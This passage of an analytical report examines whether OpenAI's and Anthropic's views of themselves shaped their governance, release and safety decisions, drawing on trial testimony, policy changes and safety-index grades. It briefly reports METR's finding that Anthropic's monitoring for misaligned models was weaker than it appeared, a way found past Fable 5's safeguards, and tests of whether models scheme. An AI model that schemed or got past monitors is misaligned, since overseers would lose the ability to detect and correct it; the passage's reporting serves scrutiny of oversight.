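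The need for capital, perhaps with some hope of personal gain, explains why the founders stopped relying on a nonprofit, but not why they capped investors' returns or left a nonprofit board in charge, which an ordinary start-up would not have done. The mission seems to have limited the kind of company they would create. This limit did not yet cost them much funding, since Altman reported that potential investors seemed to like the structure, and few investors expect to make more than 100 times their money.

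### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The nonprofit controlled the company, so its directors had the legal right to replace the chief executive without asking investors, and their duty was to the mission. In a 2022 message to Musk, Altman had written that the board could even cancel all equity if safety required it.

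The directors' testimony suggests that they removed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of any particular model. Toner described a pattern of behaviour that raised doubts about his honesty, and said the process began when Sutskever, also on the board, came to her with serious concerns. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that Altman resisted oversight and that senior leaders had also complained about him. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* adds that the way OpenAI deployed GPT-4 in India was one of the things that had worried the board.

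Murati gave the most specific example involving safety. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided that a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. In *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that she answered no when asked whether he had been telling the truth. According to TokenFeed, she checked with the company's top lawyer and made sure the model went through the review. If she is right, the safety procedure worked on that occasion because an executive checked what the chief executive had told her.

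Any board might dismiss a chief executive it believed was lying. The mission had more influence on how much damage to the company the directors would accept. They had no shares in OpenAI, and a board that answered to shareholders would probably have worried much more about the harm to a company worth tens of billions of dollars. According to the staff's letter of protest, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the directors told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The remark outraged many employees, but it fits the Charter's idea that another lab could fulfil the mission.

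By the end of Monday, three days after the dismissal, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the letter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He returned late on Tuesday, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The employees who signed wrote that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". People who believed the world needed OpenAI would naturally have wanted to save it, and the board had given them almost no explanation for putting it at risk. But moving to Microsoft would have been a strange way to serve the original mission. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, described the lab as having started as a stand against the idea that giant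 corporations must control powerful technology. The threat to move makes more sense if the staff were loyal to Altman and one another, or if they never expected to have to carry it out.

Employees also had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages. The sale was back on once Altman returned, and Heeter and Clark put its size at up to $1 billion, possibly more, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If current staff had been the only sellers, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, but former employees and other investors could also sell, and holdings varied widely.

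Almost everyone signed, so any one signature is weak evidence of motive. An employee could sign out of devotion to Altman, to rescue the share sale, to save the mission, or because their teammates had. The most informative cases are people who we know distrusted Altman but still wanted him back. Sutskever had helped remove him, but by Monday he deeply regretted it and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. Murati testified that Altman had sometimes deceived her and had set executives against one another. She still wanted him to stay, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

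Personal loyalty can't easily explain the staff's behaviour. They seem to have wanted above all to keep the company together, which is also what an employee with shares would want. The share sale probably made the revolt larger and faster, but nobody knows how many would have signed the letter without it. Loyalty to the mission, in the Charter's sense of being willing to let another lab succeed instead, fits their behaviour worst.

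California Insider reports that Altman later said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. The founders had put the mission above investors in OpenAI's legal documents, but the board still depended on the staff, who could leave, and on Microsoft, which could hire them.

### Dropping the cap

OpenAI gave up the capped-profit structure in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. It had first proposed that the nonprofit keep shares in the business but give up control. It dropped the proposal to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, therefore kept control at least partly because of pressure from regulators.

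| | Nonprofit (2015) | Capped-profit company (2019) | Public benefit corporation (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What investors can earn | Nothing, since OpenAI took donations | Up to 100 times their money in the first round | No limit |
| What the nonprofit receives | Everything | Everything above the caps | The return on its own shares |
| Who has final control | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board |

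During the trial, lawyers valued the nonprofit's shares at roughly $200 billion, about a quarter of the company. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that this made it one of the richest nonprofits in the world. Whether the nonprofit gained or lost from the change depends on how well OpenAI does.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose investors and employees could have received $1 trillion in total before reaching their caps. If OpenAI eventually pays out $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules and will get about $200 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules and will get about $2.5 trillion under the new ones. So the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but worse if AGI makes OpenAI as rich as its founders imagined,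 which is the outcome they designed the cap for.

Altman testified that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This explains the 2019 decision well but the 2025 restructuring less well, because by 2023 OpenAI had already attracted $13 billion from Microsoft with its cap on investors' returns in place. However, by 2025 it wanted far more, and SoftBank had made part of a very large investment conditional on the restructuring.

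In his 2022 message to Musk, Altman defended the cap as the only way he and his colleagues had seen to raise the capital they needed and still "give the AGI to humanity". He was answering an angry former donor and had asked Zilis for advice on the wording, so he may have been overstating his attachment to the cap. Either the cap was less important to the mission than he told Musk, or OpenAI later gave up something important. The need for capital best fits the evidence on this decision, and the mission looks mostly like a justification.

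David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in 2025, as it had in a 2023 deal with Microsoft, without properly assessing what it got in return. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't pursue for lack of money, Schizer replied that it could have had more.

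### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both his claims against Altman and Brockman too late. He had accused them of breaching a charitable trust, which means misusing money given for a charitable purpose, and of unjustly enriching themselves. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, including a claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. Musk said he would appeal.

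The jury did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether the company had abandoned its mission. It also didn't reach the question of Microsoft's role, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality", while a lawyer for OpenAI told reporters it showed the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. The jury made no finding about Musk's motives.

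The trial also did not settle whether OpenAI had been careful enough. The judge repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety or arguing about it at length, because the case was about a charitable trust. Murati's testimony about the safety review therefore came up in a dispute over Altman's honesty, and the jury never had to decide whether her testimony was true.

### Closing the safety teams

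In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised 20%.

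Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. The company said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. This can be sensible, because a separate safety team often finds out about a product too late to change it. But it also makes the work harder to measure, because outsiders could ask whether one team had received its 20%, but no one can easily ask that about work spread across the company.

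OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in late 2024. Rosie Campbell, a member who left as a result, testified that the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work. OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether AI development required enormous computing power, which Microsoft's money had helped to buy. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Campbell and OpenAI's leaders could both sincerely claim to serve the mission because they disagreed about what it required. She also conceded that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI approached safety better than Musk's xAI did.

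In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had set up in 2024 to help employees and the public understand the mission. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist, and OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation. The team had only a handful of members, so closing it is weak evidence that products came first. OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it had promised is stronger evidence, because the company had named a figure in advance and keeping the promise would have slowed other work.

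### Can the mission justify anything?

Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees for *Empire of AI*, in which she argues that the mission is vague enough for the company's leaders to reinterpret it as they need. Nobody has settled what it would mean for AGI to benefit everyone. In her account, the mission first required OpenAI to be an open nonprofit, then to keep its research to itself and raise large amounts of capital, and later to get its products to as many people as possible. She thinks the mission also helped OpenAI attract talented people and money throughout these changes.

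OpenAI says the goal stayed the same and only the means changed. OpenAI (2024) wrote that a nonprofit had been right at the start, but that its leaders later realised they would have to change the structure to raise enough capital. In 2019 they had warned that they might revise the capped-profit arrangement as the world changed. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of hypocrisy, but it does little to show that the mission influenced their decisions, because the same people were deciding both what the mission required and what the company should do.

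Brockman's testimony illustrates Hao's point better than any of OpenAI's public statements. Musk's lawyer asked him about a diary entry in which he had written that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be morally bankrupt. Brockman answered that he thought doing so would "actually serve the mission", but that he would have found it hard to face himself afterwards, as reported in *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. If something Brockman thought was wrong could still serve the mission, his commitment to the mission would not have stopped him from doing it, though his conscience might have. In 2017 he and Sutskever did decide against removing Musk from the board, partly because they thought it would be immoral.

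Hao's argument works less well for the founders' refusal to let Musk control the company. In August 2017 Zilis reported to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would not negotiate on one condition, that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. That condition was far more specific than benefiting humanity, and they had stated it before they knew what they would lose by insisting on it. Musk, who said he was providing about 70% of OpenAI's cash, had threatened to stop funding it. The two wrote that they would give up their equity and let themselves be easily fired to keep working with him, but they still refused him control. He left the board the following February.

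They were also protecting their own influence, but people who cared only about that would not have offered to make themselves easy to fire. This is the clearest case in OpenAI's history of its leaders rejecting an option they badly needed because of a belief. To keep any one person from having control, they eventually chose a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive. When the board used that power in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in response.

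## Did Anthropic's view of itself shape its safety rules, releases and government work?

Court cases have made public far less of Anthropic's private correspondence than of OpenAI's, so outsiders have to judge the company mostly by what it did. They can ask of each big decision what Anthropic chose, what it lost as a result and what else could explain the choice. A loss is good evidence of conviction only if the company's leaders could foresee it, and sometimes they couldn't.

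### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research and didn't release it to the public until March 2023. An earlier release would have shown rivals what was possible, and might have started the race the founders feared. By March 2023, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and become famous. Anthropic wrote in its core views that month that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between it and the best public models was now smaller.

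The founders gave up much more by delaying than they knew at the time, since waiting let OpenAI become the best-known name in chatbots. Hardly anyone knew in 2022 how popular a chatbot would be, and OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT as a research preview. Anthropic had also raised $580 million that spring, so it had the money to wait, and a company of about forty people would have struggled to serve millions of users.

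A wish to look responsible is a poor explanation for the delay, because most people had never heard of Claude and so couldn't admire Anthropic for withholding it. The company did tell investors the story later, but that would have been a slow and uncertain way to profit from the delay.

In an internal memo that year, Amodei wrote that the way AI was developing made him think there was a 20 to 30% chance that AGI would lead to the "destruction or permanent stunting of humanity". He added that truly capable AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The Washington Post found the memo in court records, according to the excerpt on Slashdot. It was apparently an exhibit in the music publishers' copyright suit covered in PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

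A private, dated document like this is stronger evidence than a speech. When a chief executive warns the public about AI, he may be trying to impress regulators, customers or recruits, and he can adjust the warning to suit what his company has just done. Amodei wrote the memo for colleagues, before Anthropic had a product to sell to the public or a safety policy to defend. The publishers didn't sue until October 2023, so he can't have written it with their case in mind. He had fewer reasons to exaggerate than he would have had in a speech, but he did have some, because many of his staff came from the AI safety community and would have worked harder if they thought humanity was at stake.

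The memo also makes his public warnings more believable. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that in September 2025 he told an audience there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". That is the middle of the range he had given his staff three years earlier, so he probably didn't invent the public number for effect, though "really badly" is vaguer than the destruction of humanity. The number may also express a general level of worry rather than a careful forecast, which would probably have changed as AI improved and more companies joined the race.

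Anthropic's fear was real, but that doesn't prove it caused the delay in releasing Claude. Anthropic could have had the same fear and still released Claude to fund safety research, which is roughly what it did the following year.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each calling for stronger safeguards than the one below. Amodei compared them to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said level two covered powerful systems whose risks were comparable to those of other technologies. A level-three model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make a weapon capable of mass casualties.

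The rule that attracted the most attention applied if the safeguards weren't ready. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system then "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models. It also cites a longtime critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The employees were comparing the company to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

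Anthropic loosened the ropes in stages.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What could excuse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Whenever its models outgrew the safeguards that their level required | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe |
| October 2024 | If it had neither the required safeguards nor an adequate temporary substitute | A rival passing the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
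| February 2026 | If it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant | Rivals close enough that stopping alone would not help |

The policy had some effect while the stricter rules were in force. In 2024 testers spent almost a week checking whether a new Claude model had reached level three. They decided that it hadn't, and Anthropic released the model slightly late. In May 2025 Anthropic applied level-three protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without being certain that the model needed them. Earlier that month, however, it had narrowed its level-three security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The delay of a few days and the extra filters were small burdens. Anthropic never announced that the old rule had forced it to stop training a model.

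Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its safety rules in 2026 was that stopping alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. According to a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, co-founder Jared Kaplan said that Anthropic would do no good by stopping training, and Holden Karnofsky acknowledged having pushed for the change. Karnofsky, the former director of Open Philanthropy, is Daniela Amodei's husband and now works at Anthropic. Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* reports that the company wrote in June that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. Anthropic said it would pause if several well-resourced labs near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions. Fortune (2026) called such an agreement unlikely and noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing a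 week earlier.

These reasons are coherent and follow directly from the argument for taking part. But Anthropic already accepted that argument in 2023, when it also had rivals who wouldn't have stopped, and it made the promise anyway. Keeping the promise later put far more money at stake, because Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion when it made the promise to $965 billion by June 2026. Anthropic had also hoped that governments and other labs would adopt binding limits of their own, but most of them had not gone nearly as far as it wanted. Both changes happened together, so we can't tell from the timing which one mattered more.

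Critics see the rewriting as proof that the promise was worthless, since Anthropic had kept the right to release itself from it. A defender can reply that leaders shouldn't keep a promise just to look consistent if they have come to think it would make the world more dangerous. Anthropic also made the change openly, knowing that it would bring bad press, and took on new duties to publish risk reports and let outsiders review some of them. This is a good defence of the company's honesty, but a commitment to pause is useful only if it still holds when pausing would hurt the company, and this one didn't last that long.

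Anthropic can still pause training without a rule that requires it. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026, after a series of incidents alarmed the industry, Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated. OpenAI's similar response suggests that shared alarm, or fear of what regulators would do, explains the decision at least as well as anything special about Anthropic.

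### Refusing the Pentagon

The dispute with the US Defense Department is harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic had won a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and the military was already using Claude on classified networks. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wanted every government contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It did not object to most other military work.

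Defence officials set a deadline and threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it refused. Amodei refused. At the end of February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the following Wednesday the Pentagon applied the label, which cut Anthropic off from military uses of its technology, according to The Information. American officials had normally reserved such measures for suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex".

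Losing the contract was a small setback, since the whole $200 million was less than 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $14 billion that February. The label was a much greater threat because it could drive away defence contractors and other large customers. Anthropic's finance chief warned in court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic had reason to make the damage sound large because it was seeking a judge's protection, but officials had announced the threat beforehand, so Amodei knew he was taking a serious risk.

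It turned out well for Amodei commercially. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days, and by August Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly reached $70 billion. But he probably wasn't following an obvious business plan, since some of the company's own investors seemed to think he was endangering it. They complained that he wouldn't listen to experienced technology executives even about the Pentagon, according to ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information.

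He also attacked OpenAI in a private 1,600-word memo to staff about the dispute, accusing Altman of giving Trump "dictator-style praise". After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone and said he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements. The memo is more useful as evidence because he had little time to polish it. It suggests that he was angry about his rival's conduct as well as determined to keep the limits, and even he would have found it hard to separate the two motives.

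Michael's criticism of Anthropic supports the idea that its beliefs have real effects, because he thought they were strong enough to affect its products. He said on a podcast that he would let Boeing use Claude to build airliners but not fighter jets, because he couldn't trust the outputs of people "so wedded to their own policy preferences". Semafor quoted him as blaming the company's constitution, culture and staff. He had reason to exaggerate, since he was defending a punishment that Anthropic was about to challenge.

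A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The courts were deciding whether the government had acted lawfully, not whether Anthropic's limits were wise or its motives pure.

On the evidence so far, Anthropic acted out of conviction. Its limits were specific, and it stated them before it knew the consequences and kept to them afterward. Fear that staff would resign may also have discouraged it from giving in. But leaders who saw Anthropic as an ordinary supplier would probably have accepted "any lawful purpose" and left the rest to Congress.

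### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at hacking for a general release. It gave access to selected organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. About two months later it put a related model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with extra safeguards.

People often suspect that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is a way to advertise it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws, an important part of the case for giving defenders early access. Masnick (2026), a technology writer, had heard from people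 in the industry that the model was useful but not magical, and placed the announcement somewhere between hype and proper caution.

If Epoch AI is right, the danger Anthropic described was partly real and partly uncertain, and Anthropic had good reason to give defenders a head start. The delay also meant giving up some sales, because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, had a large business through which it could have sold the model at once. Yet it could still sell Mythos to the chosen organisations in the meantime, and it used the announcement to tell every other customer that it had the strongest model. Mythos was also expensive to run, so a small launch suited a company short of computing capacity. A company acting out of caution might well have made the same choice as one acting only out of commercial interest.

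The end of the delay is more troubling than its beginning. Days after Fable 5 went on sale, someone found a way past its safeguards, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, alerted the government. The Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the new Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both, as Masnick recounts. Anthropic had decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and the government disagreed almost immediately. Amodei's sincerity wouldn't have prevented this. The release also came soon after Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing, when a widely available new product would have been especially welcome, though nothing public shows that the filing affected the release date.

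### Selling shares while promising to go slowly

Many founders want to keep control of their companies after listing them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's arrangement is unusual in how completely it separates financial ownership from voting power.

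The seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and together own about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company, but their special share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over that vote. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share follows the public's votes. It disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

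Anthropic's founders each pledged to give away about $16 billion. Huxiu notes that the pledge is revocable, but people who cared mainly about money still wouldn't make it. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which an ordinary company would be unlikely to do. Neither the pledges nor the fund required the founders to give up power.

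The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, has no end date. Its four current members include the chief executive of a health charity and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees without technical knowledge of AI may find it hard to overrule founders who say a model is safe.

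Anthropic chose to go public, seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, while OpenAI waited. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported that Altman had said in September that a stock market debut would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI. Altman may have had business reasons to wait, but his decision makes it harder to argue that every leading lab had to list that autumn.

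On the day of the listing, Amodei promised "unequivocally" that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and under human control. He said that neither business nor political pressure would set the pace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading*, 2026), and that he would also build an incredibly successful company (정, *앤트로픽 "AI 개발·배포 속도 조절하면서 성공하겠다*, 2026).

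This sounds stronger than what Anthropic had put in writing. Mowshowitz read the share filing as meaning that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would adopt the rest of its own proposals for pacing AI only if the whole industry did. The speech and the filing are compatible only because Anthropic itself decides when it is confident. Huamani reports that Amodei, in his comparison with driving, gave the old speed as 60 miles an hour, so driving at 90 instead of 200 would still be 50% faster than before. He was promising to accelerate less than he could, and many listeners would not have taken "pace" to mean that.

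Anthropic's spending also makes a long pause harder. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, counted $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Estimates of the company's total commitments run from about $637 billion to $900 billion, partly because they include different contracts. Amodei replied that the spending is spread over many years and that Anthropic can afford it. If, hypothetically, Anthropic paid $800 billion in equal installments over ten years, it would owe $80 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash, so it could survive a short pause on those terms, but it might not survive a long one. Its leaders agreed to these commitments before they made the promise.

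### How would Anthropic know when to stop?

METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, had examined this kind of confidence a month earlier in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training.

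METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

This matters more for Amodei's promise than any doubt about his sincerity, because a company's promise to wait until it is sure depends on its ability to find out that it is wrong. If Anthropic's methods might miss a rising danger, its leaders could be sincerely confident and carry on when they should stop. NASA's managers were in a similar position before the Challenger launch.

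The review also counts in Anthropic's favour. The company let critics see unpublished material and accepted a damaging public verdict six days before it filed to sell shares. A company concerned only with its image would have arranged a friendlier review or a later one. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic harshly, wrote that month that it sometimes does things he greatly appreciates, "including at substantial cost", and sometimes things that deeply disappoint him.

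### Conviction, reputation or power?

Close observers tend to explain these decisions in one of three ways. Some think Anthropic's leaders believe what they say and accept the downsides. Others think a reputation for safety is simply good business. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) notes that this reputation helped the company win large corporate customers. The most critical think the leaders' belief in their own responsibility lets them justify gaining power.

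The venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who hasn't invested in Anthropic, holds the last view. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* quotes him as writing, "Part of having a 'virtuous' mission is you can rationalize all types of behaviors." He and David Sacks, a Trump ally, accuse Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that he uses fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks also called Amodei's approach "hubristic". Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a political nonprofit backed by Anthropic, replied that the critics are largely people who can't match the company's success. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't address their accusations.

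Some evidence supports the charge of regulatory capture. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 would have overridden a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill. But a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have had little reason to refuse the Pentagon or annoy the government whose rules it allegedly hoped to write.

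The three explanations often predict the same behaviour, so most of what Anthropic does can't help us choose between them. A few decisions can.

| Decision | If conviction led | If reputation led | If gaining power led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holding back Claude in 2022 | Expected | Surprising, since few people knew | Surprising, since Anthropic gave up a lead |
| Dropping the promise to pause | Somewhat surprising | Surprising, since it brought bad press | Expected |
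| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Expected | Possible, but a dangerous gamble | Surprising, since it lost influence over the military |
| Restricting Mythos | Expected | Expected | Expected, since Anthropic chose who got it |
| Founders' control of the votes | Possible | Little bearing | Expected |

Reputation is the weakest explanation. It explains why a safety-minded company can prosper, but Anthropic has several times done things that a sensible image adviser would have opposed. According to ifeng, one of its directors suggested a campaign early in 2026 about AI's promise in areas such as drug discovery, and Amodei immediately rejected it because he thought the stakes were existential. Anthropic later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with gloomy images, including gravestones. Very few companies would risk frightening people, even if it might be a clever way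 to stand out.

Choosing between conviction and power is harder because the same person can be moved by both. Someone who sincerely believes that Anthropic is the safest developer will want it to have more power, and will feel principled while gaining it. The former employee was describing this when they told the Post that colleagues thought it responsible to acquire more power. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, also pointed to money. Speaking for himself, he said that commercial pressure was one reason labs went on building technology that their own developers thought could cause human extinction.

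Anthropic has been willing to lose money, customers and the government's favour over limits on how people use its models. Since 2022 it has been much less willing to fall behind its competitors. It dropped the promise that might have forced it to, and its founders arranged to keep control even after giving away most of their wealth. Its view of itself seems to drive its decisions about how Claude is used and to limit whom it will serve. When the company decides whether to build the next model, that view seems mostly to give it reasons to continue.

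The 2022 delay is the exception. Anthropic held back a model to avoid starting a race, and gave up a lead when almost nobody was paying attention. Critics who say the people running it wanted power have to explain why they did that. Admirers have to explain why the company now says it can't hold back alone because the race has started.

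## Do labs with different self-conceptions treat safety differently?

Comparing several labs gives better evidence of whether self-conception drives decisions about safety than studying one lab, which can't show what a lab with other beliefs would have done in its place. If self-conception does drive these decisions, Anthropic, which calls itself a safety company, should be the most careful. Meta and DeepSeek, which have prided themselves on openness, should share the most. xAI is harder to predict because Elon Musk fears AI but also thinks a truth-seeking model will be safer by nature.

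### Grading nine companies

The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful AI systems. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a company survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey.

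Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Yi Zeng, head of an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, founder of a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation.

The table shows four of the six areas, along with overall scores from the previous summer's edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. Z.ai appeared in the 2025 edition under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

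| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | C | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D− | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | F | C− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | D |
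| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D− | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | F | D− |

Anthropic received the highest overall grade of the nine companies, a C+. No company scored above a C+ in the winter 2025 edition either, when the institute graded eight.

Anthropic came first, as one would expect from how it sees itself. But in risk assessment, which covers how companies test their models for dangerous abilities, it got the same grade as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reviewers praised OpenAI for covering the widest range of risks, and Anthropic for testing whether its models scheme or can do AI research on their own. None of the three had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model made people better at causing harm, and almost no company had let independent experts check its safety evaluations. OpenAI said in the survey that outside testers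 finished their work only after many of its own staff were using the model.

The three leaders differ more in governance and information sharing. A company's legal structure counts towards the governance grade, so Anthropic's trust and stated purpose probably helped it get a B. Anthropic is the only one of the nine that publishes both the standing instructions it gives its model and a detailed description of how the model should behave. Its self-conception seems to affect its organisation and disclosures more than its testing.

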